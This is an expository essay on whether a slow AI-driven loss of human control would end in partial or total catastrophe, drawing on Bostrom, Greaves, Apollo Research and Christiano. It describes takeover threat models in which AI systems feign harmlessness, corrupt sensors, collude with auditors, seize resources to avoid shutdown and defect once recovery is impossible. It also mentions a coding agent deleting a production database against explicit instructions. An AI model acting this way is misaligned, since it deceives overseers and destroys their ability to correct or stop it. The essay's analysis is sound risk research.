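# Slow onset and partial severity in AI catastrophes

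## Speed of decline and severity of outcome as separate claims

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster as large as a world war, or one from which humanity never recovers. One route to such a disaster is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside effective human direction. Definitions differ on whether people could later regain control. The scenarios that people in the field discuss most are abrupt takeovers, in which a very capable system quickly overpowers everyone. Other scenarios are slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental improvements in AI could wear away human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

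Discussion of the slow scenarios often runs two claims together:

- Humanity could lose control slowly and visibly.
- The loss would stop at a partial level, from which people could recover.

A claim about how long an AI catastrophe takes can be true while a claim about how it ends is false, and vice versa. A decline might last thirty years, with newspapers reporting each step, and still end in human extinction. A disaster might also happen in one night and leave most of the world intact.

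The inference from slow decline to partial loss has three steps: a slow decline will be visible, people will correct what they can see, and their correction will stop the decline partway. Any of these could fail. A slow decline may go unseen if nobody measures the thing that is declining. People who see it may lack the motive or the means to correct it. And a correction that starts too late may slow the decline without changing where it ends.

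The inference is attractive because it would make trial and error possible again. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for disasters that end humanity's prospects, because nobody gets a second attempt. A slow decline seems to allow many small attempts. Bostrom reasoned roughly this way about a runaway greenhouse effect, which might make the Earth like Venus, with a temperature of about 450°C. He expected that people would "hopefully" have the technology to counteract the trend before it became truly dangerous. His caution is about right, since nobody has yet checked the steps in the inference.

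### Terms

Onset is how a loss unfolds over time, from its first signs to its final state. The final state is the condition in which the decline ends, whatever path led there. Severity is how bad that condition is on a stated measure, such as deaths, welfare, control or long-run value. Persistence is how hard a harm is to interrupt or reverse once it is under way.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples that people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can never again support nearly as many people. A partial catastrophe is a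 disaster that falls short of an existential one, because much is left or because recovery remains possible.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far stronger abilities. Writers call it slow when it takes years and the progress is visible along the way. Takeoff can differ in pace from onset, which is about what happens to people. AI might improve over a decade, and a takeover might still happen within a week. AI might also improve very fast while people's position worsens slowly, because robots and factories take time to build.

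### Slow and visible, partial and recoverable

A slow process can stay hidden. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered virus with long latency and high mortality, which could spread widely before anyone fell ill. An asteroid does its damage in moments but can be visible well in advance, and Bostrom thought that people who detected one in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear-armed rocket. He added that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies. In both cases the warning comes from people looking for the threat, and speed matters mainly because it limits how long they have to look.

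A warning does not guarantee a response. Bostrom points out that observers predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it took place anyway.

A partial loss, which leaves much intact, is also different from a recoverable one, which people can reverse. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade as a disaster humanity could eventually recover from. If such a regime ruled everywhere, almost everyone would lose their political freedom for those ten years, so the loss of control would be recoverable despite being close to total. For the reverse case, he pointed to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A world government with good enough surveillance might prevent any revolt and halt progress forever without killing many people. The loss might look small if measured in deaths, yet Bostrom classed it as existential because nobody could undo it.

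His own word for the lesser disasters, "endurable", covers two distinct conditions, since people might recover from the damage or might only find ways of coping with it. People alive at the time also cannot be certain which kind of disaster they are in. Greaves imagines an evaluator speaking shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that seems very likely to be permanent, but the dictatorship might still turn out to be short-lived. Likewise, a loss that looks temporary might turn out to be permanent.

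### Four cases

Combining speed with severity gives four cases. In the table, "total" means an existential catastrophe and "partial" means anything less. All four examples are Bostrom's. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human.

| | Total | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind | India and Pakistan fight a limited nuclear war |
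| **Slow** | Evolutionary competition erodes what people value, over a very long time | Moderate global warming |

In the first case, Bostrom imagines people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. The war between India and Pakistan could wipe out whole cities, and it counts as partial only because it would not permanently destroy humankind's potential. Calling the harm partial does not mean it is acceptable. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were also sudden and partial, but much smaller in scale.

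Climate change is a useful test of whether pace determines outcome, because the same process could lead to outcomes of differing severity. Bostrom considers moderate warming endurable. In Greaves's extreme scenario, warming permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Runaway warming kills everyone, yet Bostrom classed it as a "relatively sudden" disaster, which shows how loosely people use words for speed. Someone who knew only that the temperature was rising slowly could not tell which outcome would follow. They would also need to know how strongly the warming feeds on itself and whether people would intervene.

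Reliability engineers, who study how equipment breaks down, use separate terms for how quickly an item fails and how much of its function it loses. *Z94.16*, a glossary of quality and reliability terms from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers, defines sudden and gradual failures in one pair of entries and partial and complete failures in another. A partial failure leaves an item unable to perform some of its required functions, and a complete failure leaves it unable to perform any. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, keeps the distinction between partial and complete failure in its current online vocabulary, in the entries *partial failure* (2015) and *complete failure* (2015). Neither definition mentions repair, so calling a failure partial does not imply that it can be fixed.

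Engineers' compound terms combine the speed of a failure with its extent. IISE's glossary defines a "degradation failure" as one that is both gradual and partial, and the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines a "catastrophic" failure as one that is sudden and complete. These are the combinations one would expect from the three-link inference, and IISE lists no term for a failure that is gradual and complete. In the textbook's sense of the word, a slow catastrophe is close to a contradiction. The Commission's current Electropedia entry for failure avoids this problem by using "catastrophic" to grade the severity of the consequences, regardless of speed.

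IISE also defines a sudden failure as one that nobody could have anticipated by prior examination, so the term covers predictability as well as speed. It says only that monitoring "may" reveal gradual failures beforehand and that preventive maintenance can "sometimes" avoid them. Those qualifications are about machines, where an engineer usually knows which characteristic to watch and has the authority to replace a worn part.

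Human influence over a whole society is much harder to monitor. Kulveit and his co-authors propose ways to detect and measure its loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of their argument but asks what anyone would do to correct a problem after finding it, a question that better measurement would not answer.

### Bostrom's whimpers

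The slow and total case is older than the current debate about AI. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes in 2002:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into a posthuman civilisation, one that has gone far beyond present human limits.
- In a shriek, some posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
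- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves "gradually but irrevocably" towards a state in which the things people value have vanished or almost vanished.

Bostrom defines bangs and whimpers partly by speed, but crunches and shrieks only by the final state. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals in a posthuman world. He therefore allowed that a sudden takeover could end in more than one way.

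In one of the two whimpers he thought worth describing, hostile aliens with better technology conquer a civilisation that has spread between galaxies. He classed this as a whimper only because a civilisation that large would take a long time to conquer. Its inhabitants would end up no better off than the victims of a quick attack on one planet.

The other whimper, which he took much more seriously, is evolutionary. In a related scenario that he cites, civilisations race to colonise space, and selection favours replicators that spend all their resources on sending out more colonisation probes over those that keep some for other purposes. This can happen without anyone intending it or any single step looking like a disaster.

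His remark about timing matters most for judging slow scenarios. The whimper might take very long to play out, but near-term choices could make it inevitable. Once the evolutionary process or the colonisation race has begun, it might be difficult or impossible to stop, so the only feasible remedy might be to prevent it from starting. The point of no return would then come near the beginning, before any harm was visible and possibly thousands of years before the decline ended.

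Bostrom's whimpers begin only after a posthuman civilisation exists, so they are poor evidence about whether present-day societies could decline in this way, or how likely that is. They do show that the idea of a slow but total catastrophe is coherent. His later paper *Existential Risk* revises the four classes but still defines an existential risk by premature extinction or by the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development, with no condition about speed.

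### How long "gradual" is

Recent writers on AI mostly have far shorter periods in mind than Bostrom did. Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" only means slower than an abrupt takeover, and that the process would still take just a few years, as a "slow" takeoff can. He reports that Benjamin Todd, who wrote a summary of the disempowerment argument, thought it could take perhaps five to ten years. Five years is about one parliamentary term in many countries, so a decline of that length could be obvious and still happen before laws meant to stop it took effect.

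The figure also depends on which event it counts down to. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away, partly because robotics is difficult. If both estimates were right, humanity would survive for five to nineteen years after its last chance to change the outcome. Mowshowitz found the estimates plausible and thought the point of no return might already have passed with the release of the Chinese model r1. These are informal guesses without a model or data behind them. They are still useful for reading the literature, because a writer who says "ten years" may mean the time until control is lost or the time until extinction.

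David Duvenaud, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, expects a slower start. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he described a possibly long period in which goods and services get cheaper and most people do well while the machine economy keeps growing. In his account, the dangerous phase comes later, when that economy has doubled enough times that land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. He did not say how many years that would take, which depends almost entirely on the growth rate. A thousandfold expansion, which he mentions as possible, is about ten doublings. That would take some 230 years at 3% annual growth, or ten years if the economy doubled every year.

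Duvenaud put the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100, but he does not expect the gradual process to continue uninterrupted until then. In the future he considers most likely, disempowerment gets some way along and then either an attempt to align AI with human goals fails or a much faster takeover happens, so on his view a slow beginning is weak evidence that the end will be slow.

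## Choose what severity measures

Whether a decline ends in partial loss depends on what one counts as lost. Suppose the slow process has ended, and everyone alive is healthy, well housed and free to spend the day as they like. AI systems run the companies, courts and ministries, and they decide what society builds, teaches and explores. Elections still take place, but people can't change any of this by voting, buying or protesting. This is an extreme case of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks.

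| Measure | What has happened in the comfortable world | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The process has killed nobody | None |
| Welfare | People live as well as today, or better | None, perhaps a gain |
| Control | People cannot change any large decision | Total |
| Long-run value | It depends on what the AI systems do with the future, and on whether people can take control back | Anywhere from none to nearly total |

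Someone who calls the comfortable world a partial loss may mean that nobody died, that life is still pleasant, or that humanity could still recover. The first two are part of the scenario, and the third is an open question. Two people could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

Each measure also involves choices. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would count losing it as a loss of welfare, and would score the comfortable world lower than someone who considers only how happy people are.

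### Greaves's definitions of existential catastrophe

Long-run value is the hardest of the four to specify, and most definitions of existential catastrophe rely on it. Greaves compares four approaches, which give different results for the comfortable world.

The narrowest approach counts only extinction. Greaves refines it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She says "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable regardless. This approach doesn't count the comfortable world as a catastrophe, because people still exist in it. It also doesn't count the complete replacement of humans by sentient, intelligent AI systems, because Earth-originating life of the relevant kind would continue. Greaves adds that even non-sentient AI could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if it created large numbers of beings with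 good lives. A count of human deaths can therefore overstate or understate the loss of long-run value.

A second approach is to measure severity by how things actually turned out. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. We could then judge the comfortable world only after its future had played out.

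The third approach replaces value with expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X immediate, painless extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where α is a "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. The choice can decide the verdict. Put the value of extinction at 0 and the expected value of the future, as things stand, at 100. If the comfortable world would leave an expected value of 30, its arrival costs 70, which makes it an existential catastrophe at 50% and something less at 90%.

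Greaves also has to explain what "if C" means, and her answer affects when we date losses that people notice late. She imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If evaluators treat C as news, the public's discovery of the truth counts as a separate catastrophe, because it makes the future look far worse. She prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers only what C would cause. The discovery does not cause the regime to be permanent, so the catastrophe dates from the takeover. By the same reasoning, the loss in the comfortable world could be decades old before anyone recognised it.

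A slow decline may have no single event to evaluate. If influence declines in a hundred steps that each remove 1% of the original expected value, no step comes near a 50% threshold, but the whole decline easily passes it. Greaves considers another version that avoids this problem by comparing two dates. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if the objective chances of good and bad futures have worsened enough. She leans against this version because someone would have to choose which level of theory, such as biology, psychology or social science, supplies the chances, but she thinks others could reasonably prefer it.

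The fourth approach, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use, defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. If potential means the best future that remains possible, almost nothing reduces it. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. The takeover looks like an existential catastrophe, but the best future is still possible. If potential instead means the expected value of the future assuming humanity follows the best possible policy, the comfortable world would not be a catastrophe as long as perfectly coordinated people could retake control, even if everybody expected them not to coordinate. That is a serious defect for judging slow scenarios, where people's failure to act together is often the reason for the decline. Greaves rejects both readings and concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as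 expected value.

On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She adds permanence to exclude cases such as a sadist torturing an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. This condition would also exclude a comfortable world in which people lost all control for three hundred years but were certain to regain it.

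### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Expected value over all of the future is hard to use in an emergency plan. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to give policymakers something more practical. They grade loss-of-control events on two axes. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of stopping the AI system from doing more damage and of halting whatever process it has already set off. The axes give three degrees:

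- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the threshold from a 2011 United States government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more.

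They reviewed 130 works to see where the literature falls on these axes, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate its economic cost. Of those 12, they classed eight as bounded, four as strict and none as a deviation. These counts are evidence about which outcomes writers describe concretely. They do not estimate how likely any scenario is, and they acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

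The estimates all measure severity in money, from about $3 billion for an AI system that steals "billions of dollars" to $543.5 trillion for human extinction. The extinction figure is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an estimate of $600 trillion by the jurist Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. World wealth doesn't include any value for people who would never be born, so the scale is a poor measure of long-run value.

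The scale is also logarithmic, so the worst outcomes get similar scores. In one scenario, an AI releases a lethal virus, which Stix and colleagues assume kills between 25% and 35% of the world's population, or at least two billion people. They put the cost at $120 trillion, which scores about 95.5 out of 100. They class this outcome as "bounded", which readers could mistake for "moderate".

The second axis adds less than it seems to, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. Few of the scenarios contain enough detail to put a separate dollar figure on persistence. All 12 points therefore lie on one diagonal, and the plot cannot show whether severe harms are generally hard to stop. Testing whether partial losses are recoverable would require cases off the diagonal, such as a disaster that was severe but easy to interrupt, or mild but permanent. Persistence in this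 sense also differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up.

Neither axis measures onset. In one of the bounded scenarios, which Stix and colleagues take from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, an AI email assistant gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Another Critch and Russell story, about a network of automated companies that people struggle to shut down, appears on the plot twice. It counts as bounded in the best case, where people organise a shutdown that brings decades of economic dislocation, and as strict in the worst case, where humanity perishes. Both endings follow from the same process, so no one could have predicted the ending from its pace. Stix and colleagues do discuss slow onset in the text, where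 they call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" in which people might already be on course for a bounded or strict loss before any damage appears.

In a footnote, Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method, but they still include some arguments about it. One of their four strict scenarios comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He defines this as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and he thinks extinction is its most likely form. Stix and colleagues therefore score his scenario as extinction. They do the same with an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who calls extinction one salient route to disempowerment. These may be fair readings of Dung and Carlsmith, but they leave the survivable forms of disempowerment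 without a score.

Stix and colleagues describe existential catastrophe, their boundary for strict loss, as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future. The comfortable world meets that description if it is permanent. But its economic cost might be zero or negative, because the machine economy could be far larger than today's. In that case, it would rank below a deleted database on the dollar scale. Stix and colleagues suggest measuring health or wellbeing instead of money, but people in the comfortable world are healthy and content, so those measures wouldn't capture the loss either.

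### Official definitions and the chance of regaining control

Two official definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be hard to reverse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code describes the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain that ability. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

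The two definitions classify some real cases differently. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. A literal reading of the Code covers this incident because the users could not reliably direct the system. The 2025 report's definition excludes it because they easily regained control. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one deleted database hardly meets that test.

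The next edition of the report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, February 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control can be expensive or even impossible, according to a summary by the security association ASIS. Stix and colleagues had asked whether the older wording covered a loss that people could reverse at great expense. The new wording, at least as ASIS paraphrases it, seems to cover such a loss. If so, citing the report's definition does not imply that the loss is permanent. ASIS also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is, and that some call it implausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Its 2025 edition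 used nearly the same "no clear path" condition as the older safety report.

All of these definitions concern control over AI systems. In the comfortable world, each system might obey its owner and have a working off switch, but competition would drive any owner who used the switch out of business. No model would then be out of control in the Code's sense, even though people could not control the course of events.

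Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make room for this case by changing what people have control of. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. Humans can lose that ability without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. Chin and colleagues list four requirements:

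- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety.
- The goals of the various parts of the system must fit together well enough.

Control can be partly lost, because each of its requirements can fail by degrees. The size of the loss also depends on whether we measure the control of individuals or of groups. A person in the comfortable world might set and achieve many goals, such as learning the cello or raising a child, while humanity as a group could achieve none. The loss of control would then look small in a survey of individuals and total in a study of governments. People who want comfort and get it are also not exercising control if the AI systems would keep everyone comfortable whatever anyone wanted, because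 their comfort is a foregone conclusion.

The definition's main weakness for judging catastrophes is that it is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible and does not require superintelligence. Under their definition, a broken supply chain and the end of human self-government are both losses of control. Telling them apart requires specifying who lost control, what they lost control of, and how much that matters for the future.

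### Whether long-run value has a middle

A partial loss of long-run value is possible only if futures can be moderately good. Some longtermists (people who give great weight to effects on the far future) doubt that many futures are moderately good. If nearly every lasting future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible, a permanent loss will usually be total or negligible.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, call this view Dichotomy and argue against it. The paper criticises Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It divides the effect of an action into existential impact and trajectory impact. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Existential impact is the change in P multiplied by K before the action,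 and trajectory impact is the change in K multiplied by P after the action.

In their example, governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If a future without this government is worth 100, the government's existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5, a net loss of 4. Under Bostrom's rule, governments should still form it. The 5% loss is both permanent and small, a combination that Dichotomy rules out.

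MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. The first is that any civilisation good enough to secure, say, 1% of the possible value will learn and improve until it secures 90%. They reply that a stable dictator might find out what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid finding out. The value of such a world could then lie anywhere between the extremes, depending on what the dictator wanted. This reply is stronger for the comfortable world, where what people learn about morality no longer affects the outcome and any improvement would have to come from the AI systems.

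The second argument supposes that value has a low ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth, and grant that, on a common-sense view, it has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. If that view is right, this world could be permanent and still quite close to the best. If value instead grows in proportion to the resources that go into good lives, this world is worth very little compared with what the rest of the universe could have held. People who agree on all the facts could therefore judge the same final state a mild loss or a nearly total one, depending on their view of ethics.

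The third argument is that the best use of resources may be orders of magnitude better than almost any other. A future in which AI systems pursued anything else would then be worth close to nothing, even if it was pleasant for the people in it. MacAskill and Assadi find this unproven. They also object to Dichotomy more generally, because different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If some used their share well and others wasted theirs, the total value would fall in between.

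That point gives the clearest example of a middle outcome. A critic who replied online accepted it, using the case of a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that does not. But the critic thought MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a needlessly strong claim, and that a weaker one was enough to support Bostrom's rule as a guide. The weaker claim is that most things that could become locked in, or effectively permanent, and lead away from the best outcomes would leave a world less than 10% as good as one without the lock-in, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes.

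The critic presented the 10% as an intuition. Even if it is correct, the verdict depends on the baseline. Suppose futures without a bad lock-in are worth 100, but the expected value of the future today is only 60 because things may go wrong. A locked-in world worth 9 has lost 91% by the critic's standard and 85% by Greaves's. The 85% loss meets her 50% threshold but not her 90% one.

MacAskill and Assadi include a world much like the comfortable one in their list of existential catastrophes. In it, a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves humans much as people have conserved giant pandas. They count this world as an existential catastrophe because they stipulate that its future has near-zero value. A permanent loss of control can be partial in long-run value only if value has a low upper limit or a substantial share of the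 future's resources still goes to something good, through people who kept a share or through AI systems with decent aims. How slowly people lost control is not evidence that either condition holds.

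## Identify the final state in each slow scenario

Slow scenarios usually describe the decline at length and the ending in only a sentence or two. Someone who reads for pace alone can miss that a gradual story ends in an abrupt collapse, or that it gives no reason why the loss would be permanent. It helps to find the last thing that happens first, then assess how bad it is in deaths, welfare, control and long-run value, and then look for a reason why nobody could reverse it.

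Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* as an alternative to the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Part I describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and Part II describes a failure that ends in a sudden breakdown. Both parts assume that people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and that AI progress is slow enough for companies and governments to deploy AI widely before the trouble starts. With much faster progress, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside a single AI lab.

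### Part I: what people can measure

Part I starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this method fails for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies against a measured score, so Christiano expects it to help far more with easily measured goals than with the others. His other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's control over resources.

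People will therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. The proxies work at first and later come apart from the real goals:

- Companies pursue profit, and eventually the best ways to get it are manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect on the world.
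- Police forces bring down the number of complaints by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures.
- Legislators seem to be solving problems, while citizens lose the ability to perceive what the problems are.

For a while, people notice these failures and correct them with better proxies and ad hoc rules, but Christiano expects the repairs to stop working. As society gets more complex, repairs become too hard for people to judge by reasoning, so they use trial and error for that too, and the new process also optimizes for something easy to measure. Eventually millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals work against any large reform. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

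People only partly recognize the decline in Part I. Much of the public has a vague sense that something has gone wrong, but populist reform movements mostly aim at the wrong targets. Educated people disagree about whether things are going badly, since almost everyone is getting richer for a time and the trouble resembles familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that the world has gone badly wrong.

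In the final state, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving, and people lose any real ability to influence where society goes. Part I ends with "we" having spread through the stars and present human values being one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

### Whether Part I alone is a total loss

The loss of control in Part I is total. Christiano mentions no deaths, and he says that people get richer "for a while" without saying what happens to them later. The loss of long-run value depends on how much influence human values still have. Suppose value is proportional to the resources that human values direct, and resources directed by other forces produce nothing worthwhile. If human values direct 20% of the resources, 80% of the value is lost compared with a future they direct completely. That loss is an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold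 but not at her 90% threshold. If the share is 5%, the loss is 95%, which exceeds both thresholds.

It's also unclear how human values could remain a force if people can no longer influence anything. AI systems might carry the values in a distorted form, because people trained them on measures such as reported life satisfaction. Or some people might keep a small share of property and power. The essay is compatible with both, but only in the second case could people still bargain, invest and perhaps regain influence. Christiano's explanation of why reform keeps failing suggests that the loss would be hard to reverse, and Sam Clarke later asked what could make it permanent.

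The ending also depends on how well people choose the proxies. In a later story, Christiano imagined systems that try to make the world look good to human judges. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned, and people respond by adding sensors and punishing collusion, which gives them a false sense of security. Once the systems are powerful enough, controlling the sensors is easier than improving the world, and the surest way to keep the readings high forever is to kill or completely disempower everyone who might interfere. This story begins much like Part I, with useful systems, small scandals and reasonable repairs, so an observer in the early years could not tell which ending was coming.

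### Part II: influence-seeking systems

Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Christiano compares them to corrupt bureaucrats and to companies obsessed with growth. Training an AI system involves searching through a vast number of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. A sophisticated influence-seeking policy will score well too, because good performance is how a system gains influence. Developers therefore can't use training scores alone to tell it apart from a policy that does what people want.

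Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. Influence-seekers could be common, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers reach sophisticated policies by gradually modifying simpler ones, and a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

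Once influence-seeking systems exist, people will have trouble removing them. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting power. Christiano calls attempts to suppress these systems "immune systems" and points out that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. When AI systems reason better than people, people have to automate the immune system, which may then start seeking influence too.

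For a long time, the influence-seekers provide useful services, give sensible policy advice and look as harmless as possible. Now and then one fails dramatically, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being decommissioned. People broadly understand the danger but can't tell how large it is, and protection is expensive.

While society can still recover from many automated systems failing together, a system that misbehaves can expect people to shut it down. Once recovery is impossible, the system may gain more from the chaos of such a failure than from continued obedience. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would fail, their failures would push others into conditions that their training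 did not cover, and frightened people would make mistakes. Because the breakdown would come almost as soon as recovery became impossible, people would get their clearest warning too late to act on it.

At first, the result might look like an ordinary war or industrial accident on a huge scale. Christiano thinks it differs because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. This is why he thinks the loss would be permanent, and it is a more definite reason than any he gives in Part I.

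He also describes a version without violence. Police, ministries and armies automate until human authority depends on a complicated system that nobody fully understands. One day, military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. They panic, but any response has to go through the same institutions. The final loss of control could occur years before the order that reveals it.

### Shulman's objection and Christiano's replies

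In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that phrasing like Christiano's "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He argued that any army worth having by then would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would command force that people could not overcome, and eventually not even if they united. As an example of the misreading, he cited a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews wrote that the first scenario involves human "irrelevance", not precisely extinction. Shulman thought Matthews had also mistaken influence for the power to persuade people.

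Christiano accepted much of this. He said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military as a central example. He also agreed that they had miscommunicated about the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he didn't want to make robot armies the focus. He thought failure would presumably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because AI systems would have easier ways to win than a clean war. Emphasising the army might also make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they would only buy time. Shulman replied that AI systems end up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that saying so helps people understand the end state.

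They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano thought that robot armies are not a short-term concern if the only problem is specifying goals. Developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, for example by favouring actions predicted to lead to videos that human raters find acceptable. Once things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for any human.

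Shulman pointed out that Christiano had described how this could go wrong. An AI system that aims for good videos could corrupt the camera, perhaps by secretly working with an outside attacker. Christiano answered that most ways of doing this involve intermediate steps with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and developers could penalise. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. He was also describing the failures he considered most likely. He thought the median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so failures would tend to be near misses in which people had avoided the crudest mistakes.

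Christiano's biggest concession was that people's inability to steer society would probably get worse quickly, because he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote. It described the last period in which people could have done something, and that period might seem brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors around the Sun) in 2050, he said, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He agreed that a robot takeover follows soon afterwards, perhaps on the order of a year later.

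He considered the last sentence of Part I, about spreading through the stars, the most misleading. People who cite Part I as a slow and partial catastrophe rely mainly on that sentence, because it is the only place where human values still matter to some degree in the distant future. In his clarified account, the slow phase leads to a takeover.

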